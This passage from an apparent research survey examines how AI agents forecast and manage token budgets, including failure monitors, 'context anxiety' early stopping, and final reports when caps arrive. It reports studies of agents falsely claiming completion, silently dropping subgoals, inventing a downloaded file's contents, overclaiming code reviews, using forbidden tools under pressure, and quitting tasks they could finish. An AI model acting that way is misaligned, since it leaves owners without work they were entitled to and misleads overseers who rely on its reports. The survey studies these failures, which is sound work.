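Warehouse raises the overall figures, but it is the least natural test because the agents did not know the targets they "failed" to meet. It also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. On SWE-bench, which is closer to everyday use, the policy saved 7% to 51% with no false alarms, but each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs. On Search-R1, most runs ended before an alarm could save anything.

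Agents notice failure late, but the policy probably still saves this much because it ends a run at the first "impossible", even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later. Frequent checks are therefore risky, since a single false alarm ends the run. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue may together let only 96% continue.

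The savings also leave out the cost of the checks. In use, each check is another model call, and successful runs are checked too. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 70 succeed, so each solved task costs about $1.43. A monitor costs $3 in total, saves $5 on failing runs and stops two runs that would have succeeded. The total cost falls to $98, but only 68 tasks are solved, so the cost per solved task rises to about $1.44.

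In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this accounting on recorded coding runs. At regular intervals, a model read the three latest actions and their results and estimated the chance of failure. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own runs on SWE-bench Verified, it caught 3.0% of the failures, stopped 2.5% of the successes and raised the cost per solved task by 10.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 14.3% of its failures, stopped 9.2% of its successes and raised the cost by 8.4%. These judges saw much less of each run than the models in BAGEN did, which may partly explain their poor results.

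Liang and colleagues trained small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the outcomes of past runs to predict whether a run would eventually fail. BAGEN's "impossible" instead means that the agent won't finish within its budget, so acting on it can stop a run that would have passed with more money. Each check by the small models cost about two hundredths of a cent. Their main monitor cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% on Luna's runs but made almost no difference on Sonnet's. On a harder and more expensive benchmark, it cut that cost by 24% for Luna and 31% for Sonnet, but it also stopped more than a quarter of the Luna runs that would have succeeded.

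A monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens while stopping about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For the model where the monitor saved 20.4%, a rule that used only the length of the run, without reading the agent's work, saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

### What training improves

Lin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make the estimates on an easier version of Sokoban with one box. They first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model on 794 examples with correct answers. Its accuracy at distinguishing feasible from impossible cases rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed calibrating. The low starting score gives this some support, since half the test cases were impossible and a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%. But the examples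 could also have taught the model something new about boards it can't solve.

Predicting a range was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the budget actually needed in 10.5% of feasible cases. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded good ranges raised this to 47%, with the middle of the range typically off by 28%. A version trained to give much wider ranges reached 97%, but the middle of its range was typically off by 183%, so its ranges were nearly useless for planning.

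Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning failed. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time because doing so earned an average reward of 0.1, compared with 0.021 for the untrained model. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, and half the cases were impossible.

The same training worked better in some environments than others. Coverage reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for costs in Warehouse. On SWE-bench it was zero, and barely half the model's answers were in the required format. Models trained on one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on another. A developer would therefore probably need examples from their own kind of task, although training on coding examples didn't work here.

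Some of the information an agent needs may already be in the model's internal activations. Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small models as they played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. In most of the six combinations of model and task, the classifiers could predict eventual failure from the first round or two, when predictions from the agents' visible behavior were barely better than chance. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimated the remaining length of a single answer from a model's activations. The estimate jumped by about 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to correct itself. Neither result shows that a model can report this information when asked.

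### What replay leaves out

In BAGEN, an estimate has no consequences for the agent that makes it. The paper compares each estimate with the cost of a run in which the agent wasn't economizing. Under a real cap, an agent could respond to a high estimate by skipping an optional test or choosing a shorter route, which could make an optimistic forecast come true. BAGEN leaves estimation during live runs to future work. Its models also ran with little or no reasoning and at most 800 tokens per response, so the results may understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

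Replay also judges each forecast against a single recorded ending. From the same halfway point, an agent could finish in three turns or ten, and a run that failed might have succeeded on another try. Because usage varies so much between runs of the same task, many recorded results would fall outside even a perfect forecaster's narrow ranges.

Chance doesn't account for all of the error. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical program on past runs and compared its predictions with the agents' own. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the two did about equally well before the run started, with average errors of 144,000 tokens for the program and 152,000 for the agent. During the run, the average error in predicting the remaining token use was 80,000 tokens for the program and 126,000 for the agent. The program relied on signs that were also available to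 the agent, such as the number of unfinished items in the agent's plan and the number of recent calls without progress, but the agent made less use of them.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested stated confidence, which BAGEN didn't. They asked agents for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The agents' ranges contained it 52.7% of the time at the start of a task and 77.0% during the run. The program's ranges at the start were about twice as wide and contained it 82.0% of the time. But on new kinds of task, the program's errors in predicting the remaining cost were 47% larger than the agents', and it needed 20 examples of the new kind to become more accurate than they were.

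In a replay of recorded runs, stopping runs based on the program's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than stopping them at a fixed limit, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure whether those runs had fixed the bug.

### Forecasts before the first step

Bai and colleagues let eight models inspect the code for each of 500 bugs and then predict how many tokens they would use to fix it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39, and every model underestimated. Such predictions could help a developer identify a task that will use unusually many tokens, but not set an exact budget.

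Input tokens were harder to predict than output tokens for most models, which rereading helps explain. In Kumar and Pandey's simplified case, a run of 20 turns reads 290,000 tokens, about half as many as a run of 30, so an agent that expects 20 turns and takes 30 underestimates its turns by a third and its input by about half. BAGEN counts only new tokens, so the models it tested were optimistic even without the effect of rereading.

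Predicting a task's cost can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task. Sonnet 4.5's predictions cost about a third as much as the task, and GPT-5.2's cost less than 6% as much.

When agents forecast time, they have tended to err in the opposite direction and guess too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three newer agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs without a limit. The forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Claude Fable 5.1. All three agents gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runs took 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for tasks that took them seconds.

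One possible reason is that models learn about durations from text about people, who work more slowly. That can't fully explain the overestimates, because in a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, an earlier model, Fable 5, predicted that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would. The same agent may underestimate the tokens it will use and overestimate the minutes, so a developer can't correct both forecasts with one rule.

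Keeping to a time limit is also a different skill from forecasting how long a task will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for a set time, it typically missed by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. An agent can check a clock while working to a limit, but it has to make a forecast before it starts.

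## Why do some agents stop while budget remains?

Some agents stop with much of their budget unused, even though agents usually underestimate how much a task will require, which ought to make them run too long. This can happen when an agent underestimates its remaining budget by even more than it underestimates what the task requires.

In one form of early stopping, informally called context anxiety, a model wraps up its work because it believes its context window is nearly full. The term describes this behavior and implies nothing about feelings.

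### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described this behavior in its September 2025 post "Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5". The new model was better overall, and Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that it raised Devin's scores on end-to-end tests by 12%. But Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’* for Fortune, reported that Cognition also saw the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space, even with plenty left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving very precise but wrong estimates.

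Near the supposed limit, the model also summarized its work and wrote notes to itself more often. These habits are sensible when an agent's context window really is about to fill. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg guessed that the model had learned them by training inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

To remedy this, Cognition switched on a trial version of the model's million-token context window but capped the agent's use at 200,000 tokens, the size of the standard window. According to Nolan, the model then behaved normally. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the agent could use as much text as before and only the apparent distance to the limit had changed. But Nolan gives no success rates, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

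### Compaction and context resets

Anthropic ran into the same problem in a harness that has Claude build whole applications over several hours. Compaction (summarizing older messages) wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working on long tasks, but Anthropic reports that a context reset worked. In a reset, the harness clears the whole context window and starts a new agent, which reads structured notes on the state of the work and the next steps.

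The harness supported resets by dividing the job. One agent turned the specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left notes for its successor. The fresh agent knows only what is in the notes and files, so a poor handover loses work. Resets also use extra tokens, take time and make the harness more complicated.

The behavior largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight."

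Resets worked, but we can't tell from that why Sonnet 4.5 was stopping, because a reset empties the window, shortens the input and removes the record of failed attempts all at once. Compaction's failure is more informative because compaction also shortens the input. If long input alone had been making the model stop, compaction should have mostly fixed the problem.

### Three explanations and how to test them

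An agent may stop early because it estimates that a limit is close. Long input may also be degrading its performance, regardless of how much budget it estimates is left. Or it may have correctly estimated that the rest of the task won't fit in the remaining budget. A tester can separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
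| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived limit | The room the agent thinks it has, with the same text in its window | The agent works longer when it thinks it has more room |
| Long input | The amount of text in the window, with the same stated limit | The agent stops sooner when there is more text |
| Justified decision | The budget, set above and below what the task costs without a limit | The agent declines or stops early only when the budget is too small |

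Cognition tested the first kind of change by using a larger window, and the result suggests that agents stop early because they perceive a limit. Most other evidence comes from tests that changed several things at once or from comparisons of runs that happened to differ.

### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, was the first systematic study of context anxiety. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so two disks take 3 moves and twelve take 4,095. The model had to write out every move.

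Six models each attempted 30 puzzles at nine sizes. They had no tools and the prompt mentioned no limit, so the experiment tests a single long answer rather than an agent's run. Another language model then read the reasoning and flagged any remark that the full answer would be too long to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up while making such a remark.

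| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven | Accuracy with 10 disks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 3% |

Sonnet 4.5, whose behavior gave rise to the term "context anxiety", ranks second from the bottom. The puzzle and Devin may well show two different behaviors, since models in the puzzle complained about the length of an answer they had yet to write, while Sonnet 4.5 in Devin was reacting to a context window filling up over many turns.

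Igbinedion and colleagues found that flagged runs were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Flagged runs that succeeded used about 2,300 more tokens (54%). These are correlations, and a model that is already struggling may be more likely to remark on the length of the answer.

Igbinedion and colleagues have only indirect evidence for their conclusion that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. After each answer, the model was shown its own solution and estimated how many tokens it contained, excluding the reasoning. The estimates were about 24% too high in flagged runs and 19% too low in the others. Because the text was already in front of the model, the experiment measured counting rather than the forecast that would have led to a decision to quit. Failed runs with a flag also used more tokens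 than failed runs without one, which fits poorly with the suggestion that models quit before making a real attempt.

Some of the quitting was justified. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that each move takes about 25 tokens for Claude models and 13 for the others. A 12-disk solution would therefore take a Claude model about 102,000 tokens, and its cap was 64,000. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have needed 53,000 of their 60,000 tokens for the moves alone, with little left for reasoning. (Sonnet 4.5 is nonetheless listed with 2% accuracy at this size, so 25 tokens per move may be too high.)

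A Claude model needs about 26,000 tokens to write out a solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which is well within its token limit. Quitting could still be reasonable, because a single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of writing all 1,023 moves without a mistake. With twelve disks, which take 4,095 moves, the chance is under 2%.

A further test gives better evidence of unjustified quitting. The models had to find the shortest path across a grid with obstacles. The authors estimated that the longest answer took about 7,000 tokens, far below every cap. Flagged runs were again markedly less accurate, but the effect on length reversed, with correct answers shorter in flagged runs than in the others.

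The flags are noisy. In a sample of 50 runs that three people also labeled, the language-model judges flagged 21% of the runs that people considered clear and missed 20% of those that people flagged.

### Training a model to keep going

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to train the behavior away. They collected correct solutions from several models, discarded those with flagged remarks, and fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning in the rest. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers and on the grids. They also trained a control model on all the correct solutions, including the flagged ones.

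| Task | Before training | Trained on unflagged solutions | Trained on all correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The training cut the flagged share from 63% to 34% with seven disks and from 28% to 12% with five. Accuracy on the puzzle improved only slightly. If each size had 30 test puzzles, as in the main experiment, the model solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. The large gain on the smallest grid came mostly from training on correct solutions of any kind, since the control model improved nearly as much.

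The seven-disk result suggests that most runs that had ended in a refusal would have failed anyway. After training, the model wrote as many as 38,000 tokens on average before giving a wrong answer. Persistence is useful only when the agent has a fair chance of success. Otherwise, the agent uses more tokens and still fails.

### Long input without any limit

Models also cut their work short when nothing suggests they are near a limit. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before math and science problems. On graduate-level science questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b reduced its reasoning from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview shortened its reasoning much less on the same questions and lost no accuracy. The largest reduction in the study, 74%, came when a model had first answered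 one unrelated question in the same conversation.

The effect begins long before the context window is full. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier math problems. The researchers read the reasoning of a related model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it briefly dismissed the added text, which was Shakespeare, as irrelevant and then continued with the problem.

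Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model's first candidate answer, when it normally checks its work. To test whether the added Shakespeare text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without the added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. When shown the same partial reasoning, the model also gave itself the highest confidence score more often with the added text (85% of cases) than without it (41%).

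Here the model stops because it is too sure that it has finished, whereas in context anxiety, Sonnet 4.5 stopped because it thought it had no room to continue. A developer can look for the difference in the agent's written reasoning, where remarks about running out of space suggest a perceived limit, and skipped checks combined with high confidence suggest an effect of long input. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of why a model acts, so the developer still needs to test the explanation that these signs suggest.

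Asking for more effort didn't help much. gpt-oss-120b reasoned a little longer on olympiad math problems when the prompt demanded maximum effort, but the Shakespeare text still cut its reasoning by 51%, as before. Fine-tuning a small model on problems with irrelevant text nearly restored the length of its reasoning, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% when the text was long. Stopping early therefore explains only part of the lost accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) similarly reports that long input makes models worse at math, question answering and coding even when they can find everything they need in it.

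### Search agents that give up

In a real run, the context window fills with the agent's own work, including its failures. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models that searched for answers to hard questions, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The agents often gave up, or offered a wrong answer they had openly doubted, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, 58.2% of runs by GLM-4.7 and 53.4% of runs by Qwen3.5-397B ended in one of these ways. These endings were also common when a model failed a question that it could answer in most of its other attempts.

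This helps explain why the search agents in the Budget Tracker experiments left most of their searches unused. Xia and colleagues had a language model label each step by whether the agent was making progress. Among runs of similar length, the agent gave up more often in those with more unproductive steps. Among runs with a similar share of unproductive steps, it also gave up more often in longer ones. Length and lack of progress both seem to matter, although both comparisons are observational.

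Telling the agent to continue achieved almost nothing. Up to two such prompts per run reduced surrenders by GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the context worked far better. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp when the harness summarized the history at different lengths:

| When the harness summarized | Surrendered | Correct | No answer | Tool calls per run |
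| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 53.4% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| At 64,000 tokens | 20.2% | 45.0% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
| At 48,000 tokens | 7.2% | 45.2% | 26.4% | 50.6 |
| At 32,000 tokens | 2.4% | 46.6% | 38.0% | 57.7 |

Between the first row and the last, surrenders fell by 51 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only about 12. Nearly all the remaining difference came from runs that ended with no answer, mostly because the agent reached its cap of 100 turns. Summarizing at 64,000 tokens brought most of the gain in accuracy with fewer calls. At lower thresholds, the agent mainly made more calls on questions it still couldn't answer.

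Compaction helped these agents but wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, as one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 was stopping for a different reason. Differences in the tasks and harnesses could also explain this, though, and Anthropic published no comparable figures.

### When declining is the right decision

Suppose a finished bug fix is worth $10, half a fix is worth nothing, and an attempt will use up a budget of $2. The agent should start only if its chance of finishing within the budget is above 20%. An agent that declines when the chance is 5% saves its owner money and gives the owner an early opportunity to raise the budget.

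Anthropic warned in its June 2026 documentation for task budgets that Claude may refuse a task, stop early or sharply reduce the task's scope when the budget is clearly insufficient, such as 20,000 tokens for a multi-hour coding task. Anthropic advised developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before adjusting anything else.

Anthropic gave no figures for how often this happens or how often Claude judges correctly. Following the advice to measure usage without a budget first would provide a baseline for testing those judgments. If a task normally takes 60,000 tokens, an agent is probably right to decline it with 20,000 available and probably wrong to decline it with 120,000. Agents forecast their own token use poorly, so they are likely both to decline tasks they could finish and to start tasks they can't.

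Reducing a task's scope is harder to judge than refusing the task. A smaller feature that works may be what the owner would have chosen, provided the agent states what it left out. If it doesn't, the agent has falsely reported the task as complete.

### The models of late 2026

Anthropic's advice to developers has changed with its models. In October 2025, *Claude 4 best practices* said that Claude might try to wrap up its work near the context limit. Its sample prompt told Claude that the harness would compact the context window automatically, and that it should not stop early over token concerns. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* does not list this problem, and describes a model that completes full tasks and behaves consistently throughout a million-token window.

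Results for the next version, Opus 5.5, were less clear-cut in an independent test. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for compacting their history. The tasks were 22 machine-learning competitions and 90 questions about US government finances that required searching a large set of documents. The harness showed each model how full its context window was, instructed it to consider compacting only when the window was 85% full, and warned it near the limit.

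With a window of 64,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly responded to the first warning by compacting their history and carrying on. Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and returned an answer. Across all window sizes, it used the compaction tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. On the finance questions with small windows, it also scored lower than when the harness compacted the history automatically.

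This resembles what Cognition saw, except that the limit was real and the warning was accurate, so Opus 5.5 wasn't misjudging how much room it had in its context window. It could have made more room but usually didn't. Devoto and colleagues didn't test whether it would have continued with the same text in its window and no warning, so their results don't show whether the warning caused it to stop.

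"Context anxiety" can also mean compacting much earlier than necessary. When researchers removed the instruction about 85%, Kimi K3's median first compaction fell from 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token window. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token window. Opus 5.5, which had hardly ever compacted, began to do so regularly, starting at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token window. An agent that compacts early keeps working, but it may discard something it needs. With windows of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness did the compacting. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

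An online summary of Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to avoid showing the model how many tokens remain. If the harness has to show a count, the summary recommends telling the model that it has ample context and shouldn't stop because of limits. The summary also describes an early stop unrelated to any stated limit. Deep in a long session, the model occasionally says what it will do next, then ends its turn without doing it. Most harnesses then end the run because the response contains no tool request.

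The advice to hide the count seems to conflict with Anthropic's task budgets, which work on Fable 5 and show it a running countdown, but the advice suits context windows and the countdown suits budgets. With compaction, an agent has little reason to stop when its window fills, but compaction doesn't restore a spent budget. If a hard cap is about to end the run, telling the agent that it has plenty of room takes away its chance to save its work.

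## What do agents hand over when the limit arrives?

What an agent can save before a cap ends its run depends on how it has worked up to then. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its checkout to a new payment company. The job has three parts: card payments, refunds and emailed receipts. The run can end in any of these ways:

| Ending | State of the checkout | Final report |
| --- | --- | --- |
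| Finished result | All three parts work | Says so, correctly |
| Honest partial result | Payments and refunds work, receipts are half-written and switched off | Says that receipts are unfinished |
| Subgoal dropped with notice | Payments and receipts work | Says that the agent left out refunds to stay within budget |
| Subgoal dropped silently | Payments and receipts work | Describes both and never mentions refunds |
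| False completion | The refund button appears but does nothing | Says that refunds work |
| Broken midway | The old system is gone and the new one is half-connected | Missing, or cut off |

An agent that stops midway and leaves a shop's checkout broken has done worse than nothing, because customers were able to pay before it started. A false claim in the agent's report can do similar damage if the shop relies on it and goes live without testing. A subgoal that the agent drops without saying so is harder to spot, since every sentence in the report may be true.

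### False completion and skipped checks

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two of these endings. The company had Claude build a copy of Anthropic's chat website over many context windows. The agent tended to attempt the whole site at once and often ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, the agent found half-written code with no notes and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the site to run again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features existed and declare the job done.

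In March 2026, Anthropic added that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person would find it plainly mediocre. In one trial, a single agent built a program for making video games. The program looked finished and its characters appeared on screen, but they didn't respond to the controls. The code connecting the characters to the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

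These observations come from a developer and don't include rates. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from coding agents' real sessions with developers against the record of what each agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

The study also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the developer's pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) wasn't updated. Another reported that all changes were in place when two of the controls it was supposed to convert were still text boxes. Much of the reported work was real, which makes such reports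 more convincing. This second set probably underrepresents subtle errors because it contains only claims that users challenged.

Agents' admissions of unfinished work seem far more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could still be above 10%, but a developer short of time would do well to check the claims of success first.

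Skipped checks explain some of the false claims. Six of the nine reports were about newly built agents, and in four of those the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Testing an earlier version doesn't cover later edits, and an agent hurrying to finish is especially likely to edit code without retesting it.

Passing its own tests is also weak evidence that an agent's work is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents extend software in stages and compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. The hidden tests' average pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's last tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. Agents generally stopped once their own tests passed. After a failed stage, they failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time.

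### Does a tight limit cause false reports?

Several experiments have tested whether agents misbehave under pressure. The largest, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), has 979 scenarios. Each gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden because of the harm it would do. The agent then receives up to 12 messages that apply increasing pressure of one of six kinds. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. Under resource pressure, the agent is eventually left with one tool call.

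Averaged over 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the highest level of pressure. This rate would probably have risen somewhat even if the messages had been neutral, because an agent at the highest level had up to 156 turns in which to use the forbidden tool, compared with 12 for an agent under no pressure, and a single use counted. It had also met many more failures, since the safe tool always returned an error.

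Some of the effect does seem to come from the messages, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after one. A control group receiving neutral messages, like the placebo that Nabi and colleagues used, would show how much of the effect is due to the original messages. Using a forbidden tool also differs from misreporting one's work, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about false completion.

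*BazaarBench* (2026) added deadlines and sales targets to the prompts of agents trading in a simulated marketplace. Attempts to promise the same item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, and all five models made more of them. The agents also made more deals (1,921 instead of 1,457), so the rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals. The deadlines may not have caused even that increase, because *BazaarBench* added the sales targets at the same time.

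*DecepEval* (2026) comes closer to showing false completion. Its agents deceived more often under pressure in all three types of task. In one coding case, the agent understood that a defect remained but overstated how much it had completed after being told to deliver immediately and warned that an honest report would bring a penalty. The threatened penalty may explain the overstatement, so the agent might have done the same without a deadline.

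The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* summarizes Anthropic research that found an activation pattern inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers labeled "desperate". The pattern became active when the model recognized that it was using up its token budget. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote broken code, took shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. This suggests one way a limit could cause bad work, but amplifying the pattern may have much stronger effects than an ordinary shortage of tokens.

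The post's own small experiment, with 250 single answers from the same model, suggests that a model may also simply run into a cap it doesn't know about. An undisclosed cap of 250 tokens cut off 82% of the answers it applied to, because the model wrote at its normal length. When the prompt said that about 500 tokens remained, every answer was correct. But the experiment didn't enforce that budget, so these answers also had more room, and the comparison can't show that disclosure would help under a real cap. It does suggest that mentioning a shortage doesn't necessarily ruin the answers.

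Agents often claim to have finished work they haven't, even when no limit is tight. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review every file in five collections, such as the code of a billing service. Each collection fit in the context window, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents. The researchers planted defects in the files and checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

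| Review and report | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, without saying so | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Making agents delegate work to sub-agents led them to open more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

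These rates don't apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. But the result shows that agents can make false claims without a tight limit. The researchers also cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors in coding traffic.

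Other obstacles produce the same behavior. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with constraints such as broken tools. All 11 agents sometimes concealed failures. In one example, an agent failed to download a file, invented its contents, saved them and reported success.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent can earn a reward for a convincing report without having done the work, and it may score lower if it admits a gap. They add that finite budgets might make this worse, since the work becomes harder to do while claiming to have done it stays easy. They didn't test either idea.

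A limit can produce many more misleading reports by leaving more runs unfinished, even if agents misreport unfinished runs at the same rate. The share of runs with a misleading report equals the share left unfinished multiplied by the share of unfinished runs that the agent misreports. In the file reviews, that is 67.9% × 80.4%, or about 55%. If a tight cap left 90% of reviews unfinished and agents misreported them just as often, about 72% of runs would have misleading reports.

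These studies don't show whether a limit also makes agents less honest, because none of them ran the same tasks at several budgets with neutral wording and compared only the unfinished runs.

### Anytime algorithms

Computer scientists worked on usable partial results long before language-model agents existed. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for a procedure that can be stopped at any moment and still give an answer, with better answers the longer it runs. A delivery company's route planner can work this way by starting with any valid route and then swapping stops to shorten it.

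A performance profile describes how the expected quality of an algorithm's result changes with running time. A planner should keep running the algorithm as long as the expected gain from another moment is worth more than the delay. Nabi and colleagues measured a few points of a similar relationship for an agent, between its token budget and its success rate. On a set of 18 buggy programs, their agent succeeded in 63.0% of runs with enough tokens for about one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four. The second attempt's worth of tokens added 7.8 percentage points, and the next two added an average of 5.8 each.

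Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the theory further, distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm can stop without warning and still return a useful answer. A contract algorithm needs its running time set in advance so that it can schedule its work, and it may return nothing useful if it stops sooner.

The checkout job can illustrate the difference. Suppose each part takes 20 turns to build, and testing and saving a working version takes another 2. An agent that saves after each part has something usable after 22, 44 and 66 turns. An agent that works on all three parts together finishes after 60 turns but has nothing usable before then. If each part is worth a third of the total, the agents deliver:

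| Cap in turns | Saves after each part | Builds everything at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 33% | 0% |
| 50 | 67% | 0% |
| 60 | 67% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 100% |

Building everything at once is the better plan for an agent that knows it will have exactly 60 turns. If the four caps are equally likely, saving after each part delivers 67% of the value on average, compared with 50% for building everything at once. An agent that doesn't know its cap should therefore work so that an interruption loses little. Building everything at once is risky even when the cap is known, because the task may take more than 60 turns, and agents usually underestimate what a task requires.

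Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 that any contract algorithm can be made interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling its time on each run, and keeping the last finished result. With runs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, results arrive after 10, 30, 70 and 150 turns. An interruption at turn 149 leaves the 40-turn result, although a single run with a known deadline could have used all 149 turns. Once the first run has finished, the method never needs more than about four times as long to reach a given quality. For the shop, this would mean building a crude version of the whole checkout first and then a better one.

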